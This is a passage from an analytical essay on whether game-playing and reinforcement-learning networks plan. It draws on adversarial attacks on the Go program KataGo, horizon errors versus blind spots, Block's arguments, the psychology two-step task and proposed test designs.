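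Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks. It won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing a cyclic group, but it now built the loop at the side of the board instead of in a corner. Its win rate against the original KataGo fell from 97.3% to 55.8%, so it had learned a different variant of the attack, not just a stronger version of the old one.

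In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained an adversary that beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the same adversary won 27% at 65,536 visits. Wu added some of the new positions to KataGo's training data, and the researchers trained another adversary, which favoured larger, oblong loops. It won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 visits.

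They also tried a more systematic defence. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. To preserve KataGo's ordinary strength, they made only 18% of its training games against the adversary. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last one still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits by using cyclic groups. A separate adversary from outside the nine rounds also used cyclic groups, and won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

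The variants differ in the size and position of the loop and in the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues note that for a human, these differences are subtle and do not make the attack much harder to stop. A person who understood the principle could apply it to all of them. The networks seem to have learned to handle many particular kinds of loop without learning a rule that covers the rest.

This supports part of Wu's explanation. More examples corrected many errors, so the rarity of examples was part of the problem. But the networks did not switch to a general method once they had examples, perhaps because learning more special cases was easier. Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, but that the underlying problem is still unsolved because there are too many combinations to cover with examples.

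The defences did make attacks harder. The new adversaries generally needed more training for each gain in win rate than the original, and most did worse as KataGo searched more. These amounts and kinds of training were not enough, but the results do not rule out that more training would be.

### A transformer falls into the same trap

Wu blamed convolution because it forces information to travel from neighbour to neighbour. In a transformer, attention can carry information between any two points on the board in a single layer. When Wu proposed this explanation, he said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

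Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, a type of transformer designed for images, and learned only from games against itself. They estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. At 65,536 visits, it lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained against it, which again won by capturing cyclic groups. Even the original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits.

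The researchers conclude that convolution is not the cause, although they accept that a much deeper transformer might avoid the problem. At the least, a network can make the error without convolution. Repeated counting is still possible, because a transformer can also add up numbers that reach it by more than one route. But Wu expected a network to settle on that method because of convolution, so that part of the argument is now weaker.

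The choice of network may still affect how severe the problem is. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, compared a ten-block convolutional network with one of the same depth that had three transformer blocks. They tested both on 24 games played by Wang and colleagues' adversary. The mixed network reduced what they call the attack probability from 70.44% to 23.91%. It also judged ladders correctly 80% of the time, compared with 59% for the convolutional network, which suggests that a view of the whole board helps with both cyclic groups and ladders. However, no one trained a new adversary against the mixed network in this test, and KataGo had also looked secure until someone trained an adversary against it.

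Tseng and colleagues suggest self-play as the remaining possible cause, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never face an opponent that builds loops on purpose. But Ju and colleagues trained these networks on a million games between strong human players, and the convolutional one was still very vulnerable. Self-play does not seem necessary for the error either. Large cyclic groups are rare in both the human games and the self-play games.

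As with the maze networks that failed on loops, almost all the training data fitted a rule that is simpler than the correct one.

### A wrong rule in a program that looks ahead

KataGo looks ahead by design, using tree search, but it still loses to this attack. Looking ahead does not help much if the network misjudges the positions at the end of each line of play and directs the search away from the moves that would reveal the mistake.

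The results without search are harder to interpret. The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo's network playing alone, as we would expect if the network relied entirely on learned rules. But a network that looked three or four moves ahead within its own layers could lose just as confidently. If the loop were still on the board at the end of that lookahead, the network would make the same mistake and evaluate the loop as safe.

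Changing the colour of one stone can correct KataGo's judgement, even though the attack and the moves needed to stop it stay the same. If KataGo were generally unable to look ahead, its error would not depend on whether a group joined itself at one corner. The best explanation is a rule that works for nearly all groups but fails on large loops. This rule may or may not be the counting rule that Wu describes.

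An experimenter could test the network's own look-ahead by switching off external search, using groups whose loop is already broken, and varying the number of moves before the capture. If the network defended in time when the capture was two moves away but not six, and the shapes were equally familiar, that would be some evidence of a limited look-ahead. The games against the adversary cannot provide this evidence, because nearly all of them contain the one shape that KataGo misjudges.

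## Telling horizon errors from blind spots

After Tseng and colleagues published their attacks on KataGo in 2024, the writer Gwern suggested that two of them, the "gift" attack and the "atari" attack, looked like horizon problems. The disaster might come too many moves later for the network to notice, and the tree search might need a huge number of visits to find it. Wu replied that the atari attack was just another cyclic attack, and that the gift attack exploited a blind spot only two or three moves deep, with no horizon effect involved.

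A horizon error occurs when a system looks ahead correctly but not far enough. A blind spot is a class of positions that a network misjudges because its learned heuristic is wrong there, no matter how near the refutation is. The attacks revealed a limit on KataGo's look-ahead if Gwern was right, or a blind spot if Wu was right. Looking further ahead might or might not correct a blind spot.

Wu's answer on the atari attack is easy to check against an example from Tseng and colleagues. The atari adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari (one move from capture) while it surrounds a cyclic group. The group contains bamboo joints, each made of two pairs of stones with a one-space gap between them. In the example, the adversary threatens to split one of these joints. KataGo fills the gap to keep its stones connected, which uses up the group's last liberty, and the adversary captures the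 whole group on the next move. KataGo could have captured one of the stones in atari instead. Because the capture comes only one half-move after KataGo's mistake, the mistake is hard to explain as a horizon error.

### The gift exploit

The gift attack depends on positional superko, a rule that forbids any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of stones on the whole board. Without a rule against repetition, players could capture and recapture the same stones forever.

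In the simplified position below, X is the adversary, playing Black, and O is KataGo, playing White. White's outer stones are safe.

```
3  O O O O O O O O
2  O O X X X X X O
1  O . O . X . X O
   a b c d e f g h
```

Black's group has only one eye, at f1, so it is dead. White can capture it by playing b1, d1 and f1 in that order. The trap is to start with d1, which looks faster because it leaves the group with a single liberty.

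1. White plays d1. The stones on c1 and d1 now have only one liberty between them, at b1.
2. Black plays b1 and captures both.
3. White wants to play c1, which would capture the stone on b1. But the board would then look exactly as it does in the diagram, so superko forbids the move. White has to play somewhere else.
4. Black plays c1. The group now has eyes at d1 and f1, and White can never capture it.

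White can escape only by making a large threat elsewhere at step 3. If Black answers, the board has changed, and White can recapture without repeating a position. The attacker therefore has to avoid leaving such threats on the board.

The gift would be pointless even if White could recapture at once, because White would lose two stones, take one back and return to the position in the diagram, with Black to move. Tseng and colleagues found it strange that KataGo offered the gift, since it had trained with superko rules and its network receives an input that marks the moves they forbid.

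*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes a typical game. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. From move 206 it repeatedly gave away two stones where this did no harm. At move 263 the adversary completed an eye in one of its dead groups, and from then on, giving away two stones next to that group would bring it back to life. KataGo did this at move 344. The adversary captured the stones, then completed the group's second eye at move 347. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but at move 366 it repeated the mistake on the left side of the board, and this decided the game.

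The harmless gifts suggest a habit rather than a miscalculation. Under the scoring rules in these games, captured stones do not themselves affect the score, so a network could offer two stones in thousands of training games without hurting its results.

The adversary won 91% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 visits per move, but its win rate fell sharply once KataGo had more than 1,024. Tseng and colleagues estimate that this network is already superhuman at 64 visits. They also checked whether the adversary, which used 600 visits, won simply because it searched more than its victim. Even when they did no search, the gift adversary and two others won 13% to 29% of their games against victims using 512 visits.

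Wu found that the network's raw outputs in these positions did not change when he changed the superko setting. That is strong evidence for a blind spot, because the setting can decide who wins. For example, under a variant called situational superko, whether a position counts as a repeat also depends on whose turn it is. This variant would allow White's recapture, since it was White's turn in the diagram and would be Black's turn after the recapture. A network that worked out the sequence under the rules it was given would value the gift differently under the two variants.

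His explanation is that the choice of superko rule almost never affects the correct move. Shapes like this one also occur in ordinary games, where a different order of moves usually makes them harmless. The network probably learned that the shape is safe and applied this too widely.

After Wu added positions from the attack to KataGo's training data, the same adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits against the May 2024 network. That network has the same design and size as the earlier one, so it did not need more layers to avoid the mistake. However, it may have learned only to avoid the shape, and not why the rule matters there.

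### The pass exploit

The pass exploit is even shorter. The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained used it to make KataGo pass too early.

The adversary secured one corner and left scattered stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them before counting. The computer rules in these games instead score the board automatically, and an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour. If White surrounds 100 empty points but leaves one dead black stone among them, White may get none of the 100. KataGo's version of the rules removes opposing stones only from an area so secure that its owner could keep passing without losing it. KataGo passed before it had captured the scattered stones, the adversary passed too, and the adversary won with the points from its corner.

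Against KataGo without search, this worked in 99.9% of games. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, its estimated chance of winning was always above 99.5%, and its predicted winning margin averaged 134.5 points. One move later, it lost by an average of 86 points.

A small amount of search stopped the attack. With 8 visits, KataGo lost 88% of its games when the adversary simulated its search exactly, but only 15% when the adversary assumed it did not search. With 16 visits, it lost only 8% even when its search was simulated exactly, and with 32 or more it lost none.

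Passing was a real mistake, even though KataGo would probably have won these games under human rules. Wang and colleagues point out that they had switched off the features that make KataGo play for human scoring. The network also receives the current rules as an input, and the rules used here were at least as common in its training as any other set. But KataGo may have judged correctly which stones were dead and gone wrong only about when the game could safely end, so the exploit is poor evidence about its ability to calculate.

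The positions were not too hard for a neural network to evaluate. The adversary's network has only 6 blocks, compared with KataGo's 40, yet it predicted that it would win 98.6% of the time in the same sample, and it won 98.8% of the time.

### Five checks

Five questions together can help distinguish a horizon error from a blind spot, though no single observation is enough. The table gives the answers for a chess program that searches to a fixed depth and for the three exploits.

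| Check | Fixed-depth chess program | Gift | Pass | Cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the error vanish once search reaches the refutation? | Yes | Mostly, above 1,024 visits | Yes, from 32 visits | Often, but some errors remain at a billion visits |
| Does it depend on the refutation's distance? | Yes, with a sharp cut-off | Not tested; the distance is always short | Not tested; the refutation is the next move | Partly |
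| Does a small edit that keeps the distance remove it? | No | Not tested | Not tested | Yes |
| Does confidence change gradually or at once? | At once | Not reported | No change before the final pass | Usually at once |
| Do weak humans see the answer? | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

**More search.** The gift and pass exploits fade with more search, as a chess program's horizon errors do, so by this check alone they would count as horizon errors. The cyclic exploit mostly does not fade, but that result is ambiguous too, because even a billion visits may not reach the refutation if almost none of them explore the line that leads to it.

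In the chess program, only distance matters. Distance also has some effect in the cyclic exploit, since the adversary set longer traps as its opponents searched more. But Wang and colleagues studied six positions in which the capture came only three moves after KataGo's last chance to avoid it. With 5,000 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all six. It got two right with 50,000 visits and five with 500,000, while the sixth needed more than a million. KataGo reads ladders of over sixty moves, so three moves is not generally too far ahead for it to read.

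**Small edits** are the most informative check because they change the pattern but not the calculation. If a program judges positions by counting material at a fixed depth, its error should remain after an edit that doesn't change the line. In cyclic positions, breaking the loop removes the error. Tseng and colleagues give an example on an 11 × 11 board, using their transformer with 512 visits. Black was winning, but the program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the loop, the estimate fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the program also judged the original position correctly, at 6.5%. This therefore looks like a horizon error by the first check, but the edit reveals a blind spot.

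For the gift, changing the superko setting is the reverse of such an edit. It leaves the stones where they are but can change the right answer, and the network's estimate stays the same.

Confidence can drop suddenly with either a horizon error or a blind spot. A chess program's score drops as soon as the loss comes within its search depth, and a network's estimate can drop as soon as a misleading feature disappears. The timing of the drop is more useful for telling the two apart. A fixed-depth program's score should drop at about the same distance from each loss, whereas KataGo's estimate often drops one move before a doomed cyclic group is captured, and in some games it swings up and down before it settles. A gradual fall would suggest that evidence built up during the search, but this could happen with either kind of error.

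According to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur can almost always avoid these Go traps. In the gift position, the amateur would just connect the stones. Finding the right move therefore doesn't require deep calculation, but the program's mistake could still be a horizon error. In chess, for example, a beginner can see that a trapped bishop is lost, while a depth-limited program keeps giving up pawns to delay the capture.

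Human players can also find the correct move for the wrong reason. Some Go beginners hurry to capture stones that are already dead, which happens to protect them from several of these attacks. Tseng and colleagues therefore count only correct moves that people make intentionally, and they point out that beginners lose this protection when they learn that such captures waste moves.

### How a short refutation hides from a search

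KataGo is harder to classify than the chess program because its search has no fixed depth. The policy and value networks decide where the visits go, so an error in them also affects how far the search sees. At each position, the search chooses the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · p(c) · √N / (1 + n(c))

V(c) is the average value of move c so far, p(c) is the probability the policy network gives it, N is the total number of visits to all moves from this position, and n(c) is the number of visits to c. The constant α controls how much the search explores.

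Take a refutation that is the opponent's very next move but that the search has not tried yet, so n(c) = 0. Its assumed value is lower than that of the favourite move by a gap of Δ. The favourite has had nearly all the visits, so its own bonus is close to zero. The search therefore first tries the refutation when

α · p(c) · √N ≥ Δ, and therefore N ≥ (Δ / (α · p(c)))²

With α = 1 and a gap of 0.2, the search first tries a move with a probability of 1% after about 400 visits, and a move with a probability of 0.1% after about 40,000. A tenfold drop in probability thus requires a hundred times as many visits. (KataGo's actual settings are more complicated, but the principle is the same.) Only visits that reach the position in question count, so if the refutation needs two unlikely moves in a row, the required visits multiply.

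A program with 512 visits would then miss a refutation one half-move away that it might find with 100,000. From the results alone, this would look like a short horizon. A fairer test is to try the program on ordinary positions whose refutations are just as far away. If it usually finds those refutations with 512 visits, its search was deep enough, and the network directed the search to the wrong moves.

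Errors in the value network can hide the refutation for longer. Even when the search tries the right move, the estimate is still wrong, so it does not lead the search to explore that move further. In the gift position, the network probably still evaluates Black's group as dead after the capture, because White can usually recapture in such shapes. The estimate would then not change until the search reached the move that completes Black's second eye.

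Gwern's suggestion that low estimates keep the search from examining the disaster is therefore compatible with Wu's blind-spot explanation, though they disagree about where the problem starts. The evidence about superko suggests that it starts with the network misjudging a short sequence, and that the limited search then fails to correct the error.

Human attempts to copy the attacks show how much the result depends on where KataGo's search puts its visits. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, used the gift attack to beat KataGo when it played without search. Several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo did not offer the stones, although he set up the shapes easily. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the attack works only within a narrow range, where KataGo searches the area enough to favor the gift but not enough to find what follows. If there are valuable moves elsewhere,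 KataGo plays those instead, and if there are none, its search assumes the opponent will reply locally and finds the capture. A fixed-depth chess program would search the losing line to the same depth whatever the value of moves elsewhere.

Pelrine needed more than twenty attempts to beat KataGo at 512 visits with one version of the cyclic attack. In the game he won, he threatened to cut off a "tail" of stones attached to the cyclic group. KataGo's search apparently found that saving the tail would lose the whole group, so it played elsewhere and let him take the tail. It then had one more chance to save the group and missed it. *Positional adversarial training* suggests that the threat worked because it was a natural, valuable move for another reason, so KataGo's search did not closely examine its effect on the cyclic group.

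### Horizon errors without external search

A network that plays without external search has no visits to count, but it could still have a horizon if it looks ahead within its own layers. If so, it should make more errors as the refutation moves further away in otherwise similar positions. More computation should let it find more distant refutations, and an edit that changes the pattern but not the distance to the refutation should have little effect on its error rate.

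Calling a failure a horizon error requires knowing how far ahead the network normally looks. If it looked only one half-move ahead, every longer trap, including the gift, would lie beyond its horizon. But Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's network plays at the level of a weak professional without search. To play that well, it must handle many tactical sequences longer than the gift, whether by look-ahead or by heuristics, so the gift's length alone does not explain why the network fails on it.

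Bush and colleagues' Sokoban corridors come closest to demonstrating a horizon error. The agent's premature push depended on the corridor's length, disappeared with more thinking steps, and coincided with an unfinished plan. However, part of the delay in completing the plan could still come from the time information takes to cross the board.

The language models that Xu and colleagues tested on long star graphs may have made a similar error when they named nodes too far from the centre, but nobody has observed them stop tracing the path early.

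No one has shown a horizon error in a chess or Go network playing without search. Cruz found that Leela represents the seventh move only weakly, which suggests where a horizon might be, but this finding concerns the network's internal state, not its mistakes. To look for the errors, an experimenter could collect puzzles with the same type of line and equally familiar patterns, in which the move that justifies the first one comes third, fifth, seventh or ninth. If the network's success rate fell steeply once that move came later than the fifth or seventh, and the drop came later still in a version with more layers, that would be good evidence of a horizon. The set would have to include puzzles that the network gets wrong, which Jenner and colleagues filtered out.

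## What trap tests cannot show

When a network passes a trap test, the usual inference is:

1. A network that relies only on heuristics falls into this trap.
2. This network avoided the trap.
3. So this network plans.

The inference from a failure is:

1. A network that plans avoids this trap.
2. This network fell into the trap.
3. So this network does not plan.

Some networks avoid traps without planning, and some networks that plan still fall into them, so a trap test can only make it more or less likely that a network plans.

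### Passing without planning

A greedy agent with exact long-run values avoids every trap just by choosing the move with the highest value. Leela Zero's ladder detectors can use a stone on the far side of the board to detect that a ladder fails, without calculating the moves in between.

The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that does even less. He was arguing against the view that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything a person types. Suppose a large team lists every conversation that someone could type in an hour, and keeps those in which one side's replies are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite. Each time a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on the list that start with everything typed so far, picks one at random, and types its next line. The machine would converse as sensibly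 as a human, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies came from the people who wrote the list.

Block also describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. He plays brilliantly and would avoid any trap that the grandmasters avoid, without looking ahead.

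A trained network is more like the machine than the man, because it gets no outside help during the test. It could still count as planning even though all its abilities came from training. Training can store the results of someone else's search, or it can produce a network that searches for itself. Block replies to a similar objection about programmed machines by arguing that programmers can give a machine general methods for solving problems, and that the answers it then works out are its own.

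A network's size limits how many prepared replies it can store. In one version of Block's machine, the programmers prepare one reply to each thing the person might say. A chess table built this way, with 30 possible moves for the opponent at each turn, would need about 24 million entries for the fifth turn alone and about 590 trillion for the tenth. Leela's network has 109 million parameters, so it cannot play whole games from such a table. But a table for a published set of 1,000 traps needs only 1,000 entries. Testing a network on new positions rules out the possibility that it is using a table of old ones, but it could still be using a heuristic that covers many positions.

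*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. On that view, a difference in method should produce some difference in behaviour. For example, a table of chess moves would give bad moves if the tester changed the rules, while a planner given the new rules could adapt. Block could reply that the programmers might add tables for the new rules too. Behavioural tests can therefore rule out any particular table, but not every possible one.

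### Planning and still failing

A planner can fail because the refutation lies beyond its search depth, as old chess programs did. It can also search deeply enough but with a wrong model of the rules. In the small Sokoban level where pushing the nearest box onto its target blocks the corridor, an agent whose model of the rules allowed pulling boxes would not avoid that push, because it would plan to pull the box out later.

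A planner may also have a different goal from the one the tester assumes. With the usual Sokoban rewards, the tempting push leads to a total of −11 and the 17-move solution to +10.3. Suppose, though, that each reward counts for only 80% as much to the agent as it would have one move earlier. The push is then worth about 0.50 and the solution about 0.15, so the agent can work out both lines perfectly and still choose the push. At 90%, the push would be worth about 0 and the solution about 1.80, so the agent would solve the level. A tester who saw only the moves could wrongly conclude that the first agent doesn't look ahead.

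Block argues that a machine might be able to act intelligently but not do it because it believes that would be against its interests. He therefore distinguishes a capacity from a disposition, which is what a system tends to do in given circumstances. A trap test measures a disposition, so failing it may not show whether the system lacks the capacity to plan.

Finally, other parts of a network can override its plan. Sandmann and colleagues found chess puzzles whose solutions appeared in Leela's middle layers but not in its final output. When they steered the network away from a preference for safe moves, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

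### How much one result is worth

Suppose a planning network avoids 90% of a certain kind of trap, and a network with a rich set of heuristics avoids 60%. These numbers are invented. A tester who starts out undecided gives each possibility a probability of 50%. If the network passes one test, the probability that it plans becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%

If it fails, the probability becomes

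(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 20%

The pass is only weak evidence of planning, because a heuristic network would probably have passed too. A heuristic network is four times as likely as a planner to fail, so the failure is stronger evidence against planning.

With harder traps, a pass can be stronger evidence than a failure. Suppose planners avoid 45% of the traps and heuristic networks avoid only 5%. If the probability that a network plans starts at 50%, a pass raises it to 90%, but a failure lowers it only to about 37%, because planners also fall into most of these traps.

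Repeating the test helps only if the traps are different enough. With the original numbers, each independent pass multiplies the odds that the network plans by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Ten such passes would raise even odds to about 58 to 1, a probability of 98%.

But ten ladders with breakers in slightly different places are not independent tests, because a network that has learned to scan the diagonal will probably pass them all, and one that hasn't will probably fail most of them. Suppose 60% of heuristic networks have learned the scan, 90% of planners read far enough, and each network passes either all ten or none. Starting from even odds that a network plans, ten passes would raise the probability to 60%, the same as one pass would. If the ten traps were two each of five unrelated kinds, the probability would rise to about 88%.

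Nobody knows the true pass rates. Measuring how often heuristics alone succeed would require a strong network that is known not to plan. The small network that Jenner and colleagues used to filter their chess puzzles is only a rough substitute for such a network.

### Separating plans from habits in psychology

Psychologists have the same problem with people and animals. Their traditional test is outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press one lever for food of one flavour and a second lever for food of another. Away from the levers, the experimenters then make one flavour unpleasant by pairing it with illness. When the rat returns to the levers, which now deliver no food, it should avoid the one for the unpleasant flavour if it expects a particular flavour from each. A rat that presses out of habit should not avoid that lever, because it has learned only that pressing either one used to produce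 food.

In reinforcement learning, an agent that predicts the consequences of its actions is called model-based, as opposed to model-free.

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the two-step task to separate these strategies over many choices. In each trial, a person first chooses option A or B. Option A leads to state a in 70% of trials and to state b in the rest, while option B does the reverse. The person then makes a second choice in that state and either wins money or gets nothing. The chances of winning drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so the person has to keep learning.

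The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose someone chooses A, unexpectedly lands in b, and wins. A habit learner becomes more likely to choose A, because a reward followed it, while a planner becomes more likely to choose B, because B usually leads to b.

| Previous trial | Habit learner's tendency | Planner's tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Repeat | Repeat |
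| Common transition, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, win | Repeat | Switch |
| Rare transition, no win | Switch | Repeat |

Seventeen people completed 201 trials each, and their choices showed both patterns. Daw and colleagues fitted a model that combined the two strategies, and the median weight was 61% for habit and 39% for planning. They also found signs of both strategies in the ventral striatum, a brain region that researchers had associated with model-free learning.

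### Habits that imitate planning

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, tested the task on simulated agents whose methods they knew. Each agent played ten sessions of 10,000 trials. On the original task, the best habit learner won 55.8% of its trials and the best planner won 55.7%, so their scores did not distinguish them. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found in simulations that planning gives no advantage on this task.

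Akam and colleagues therefore simulated a simpler version of the task in which planning helps more. The common transition occurred 80% of the time, and each state offered only one action. One state gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials. The planner now earned a reward on 64.9% of its trials and the habit learner on 59.4%.

But in this version, the ordinary habit learner also seemed to plan. It was less likely to repeat a choice after a win that followed a rare transition, although it took no account of transitions. This happened because its preference tended to be weak already before such trials. Suppose state a is currently the better one, so A is the right choice. Choosing A produces a rare transition and a win 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), while choosing B does so 16% of the time (0.2 × 0.8). A win after a rare transition therefore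 tends to follow the wrong choice. The agent mostly makes wrong choices when it has no strong preference, and a weak preference makes it more likely to switch whatever the outcome. The false sign of planning disappeared when the analysis also accounted for whether each choice had been right.

Two other strategies were harder to detect. The first, which Akam and colleagues call reward-as-cue, follows a fixed rule based on the previous trial:

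- After a win in a or a loss in b, choose A.
- After a win in b or a loss in a, choose B.

This rule reproduces the planner's column in the table above without predicting where A or B will lead. It did better than the ordinary habit learners. It can be distinguished from a planner because its choice depends only on the latest trial, whereas a planner's also depends on earlier trials.

The other strategy, called latent-state, tracks which state is probably better. If its estimate that state a is better starts at 50%, a win there raises it to 80%, and a second win raises it to about 94% (ignoring the small chance of a swap in between). It then follows a fixed rule, choosing A when state a seems better and B when state b does. Earlier trials influence this agent much as they influence a planner, and its win rate was not significantly different from the planner's. Akam and colleagues told the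 two apart by checking which model fitted the simulated choices better, but they warn that this will be harder with smaller sets of real data.

Akam and colleagues do not think such habits explain most of the human results. An agent needs long experience to discover the rules, but people in these experiments completed only about 200 trials and had learned about the task's structure beforehand. A neural network may train on billions of moves, so it has far more opportunity to learn such a shortcut. The latent-state agent also has a limited model of the world, since it infers a fact it cannot see. Akam and colleagues suggest that model-based and model-free learning may be better seen as a spectrum.

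One remedy is to change where the first choices lead. In *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, the common and rare transitions occasionally swap, so A starts leading mostly to b. After a swap, a win in a is no longer always a reason to choose A, and the fixed rules fail. A planner can learn the new transitions and adapt its choices.

Even outcome devaluation is not a perfect test, because an agent can pass it without simulating a sequence of actions. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* discusses agents that store a successor representation, a prediction of how often each state will follow the current one. Suppose a rat with this representation has learned that the left lever leads to cherry food and the right one to banana. If cherry drops in value from 1 to −1, combining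 the stored predictions with the new values immediately favours the right lever. If the experimenters instead swapped what the levers delivered, the stored predictions would be wrong until the rat learned new ones.

### Foraging agents that return to food

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) applied methods from the study of animals to networks trained without a planner. Their agents live in ForageWorld, a simulated arena of 96 × 96 squares, and they see only the nearest 9 × 11. They have to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Their food is cows, which wander around certain patches and run out for a time when eaten. Each episode has a new arena, and agents earn rewards for keeping their health, food, water and energy above half.

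The trained agents first explored in widening loops, then returned to food patches they had found, often by direct routes. Across 7,978 choices between patches, five agents favoured those they had visited recently and those where they had seen more cows. They also tended to avoid patches where they had met more predators, though this effect was much smaller.

These results are good evidence of memory, since agents without a recurrent memory often got stuck in small loops and died much sooner. The evidence for planning is weaker, because a rule such as "return to a recent patch with many cows" could produce the same preferences. An agent following that rule would need to remember the patch and head towards it, but not to compare routes or predict what it would find there.

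Simmons-Edler and colleagues also trained probes to predict the agent's position from its internal state. The probes did better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps ahead, which the researchers interpret as evidence of long-range planning. But an agent's present position can also help predict its future one. For example, an agent near the edge of the arena will probably be closer to the middle later. A fairer baseline than chance would be a probe given the agent's position and direction but not its internal state.

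The training procedure also had these agents estimate their position relative to where they started. Without this task, the probes did no better than chance and the agents did worse in large arenas, but the agents' patterns of movement changed little, so the planning-like behaviour did not depend entirely on the information that the probes had found. The researchers do not report changing that information to see whether the agent would go somewhere else.

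The study thus supports the claim that a network without a built-in planner can remember places and choose between them in a complex environment. It does not establish that the network forms a route and acts on it. Researchers could test this by letting an agent explore, then showing it that a wall now blocks its usual route to a patch. If it took a suitable detour without first walking to the wall, that would be better evidence of planning.

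### Four stronger designs

The result of a single trap test has many possible explanations. The four designs below can rule out more of them and are listed from weakest to strongest. The order is only a guide, since a weaker design done carefully can be more informative than a stronger one done carelessly.

To vary trap depth, the tester builds similar traps in which the refutation comes after two, four, six or more moves. A planner with limited depth should do well up to a certain point and then get worse. But as with the Sokoban corridors, longer traps may differ in other ways that also cause errors.

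A tester can control computing time by keeping the position the same and giving the system more or less time before it must move. This avoids the problem that deeper traps may look less familiar. The thinking steps in the Sokoban experiments are an example. Combining them with corridors of different lengths was more informative than either design alone, but it still might not distinguish a plan from a slow rule. Testers have no simple way to vary the time for a network that makes only one pass per move.

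Another test changes the goal or the rules without retraining the network. A network that has only stored which moves used to work should keep choosing them after they stop working. The tester must give the network information about the change or let it observe the change, because even a planner cannot adapt to a rule it has no information about. Changing the rules is usually more informative than changing only the rewards, since a successor representation can cope with new rewards. The network should not have encountered that kind of change in training. Otherwise it may have learned a separate habit for each version, as the latent-state agent learned to switch between two. A failure is hard to interpret if the network has no suitable way to receive the new instructions.

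The strongest test is to look for a plan inside the network and then change it, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent. They also found that the agent's plans emerged during training at about the same time as its ability to benefit from extra thinking time, which links the internal evidence to the behaviour.

An intervention directly tests how the network chooses its actions, whereas with the other designs researchers have to infer this from its successes and failures. But the researcher has to guess what form the plan takes, and if the guess is wrong, the experiment may find nothing even though the network plans. A planted pattern might also trigger a heuristic instead of replacing part of a plan, and comparing it with random patterns cannot fully rule this out.

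The designs are most convincing together, because their weaknesses differ. Suppose a network needs more time for deeper traps, adapts when a new rule makes the tempting move safe, and changes its move when someone edits its predicted future moves. A heuristic might explain any one of these results, but a heuristic that explains all three is much harder to find.

### What behavioural tests do well

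Behavioural tests need no access to a network's parameters. Many companies do not release the parameters of their language models, so outside researchers often have only the models' answers to study. Xu and colleagues, for example, used only GPT-5.4's answers to test its look-ahead on star graphs.

These tests also do not require a theory of how the network represents a plan. The adversary that beat KataGo found the cyclic-group weakness by playing games, and researchers looked for a cause inside the network afterwards. Even internal interventions depend on behaviour, because researchers have to show that the intervention changes the system's choice.

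For some purposes, a system's behavior matters more than the process behind it. Someone who relies on a chess program to find a mate gains nothing from a correct plan in its middle layers if it plays another move. A Go program that loses a large group has a serious weakness whether the cause is a short search or a wrong heuristic. But the cause matters when choosing a remedy, since more search may fix a horizon error but do little for a blind spot. It also matters when predicting how the program will play in untested positions.
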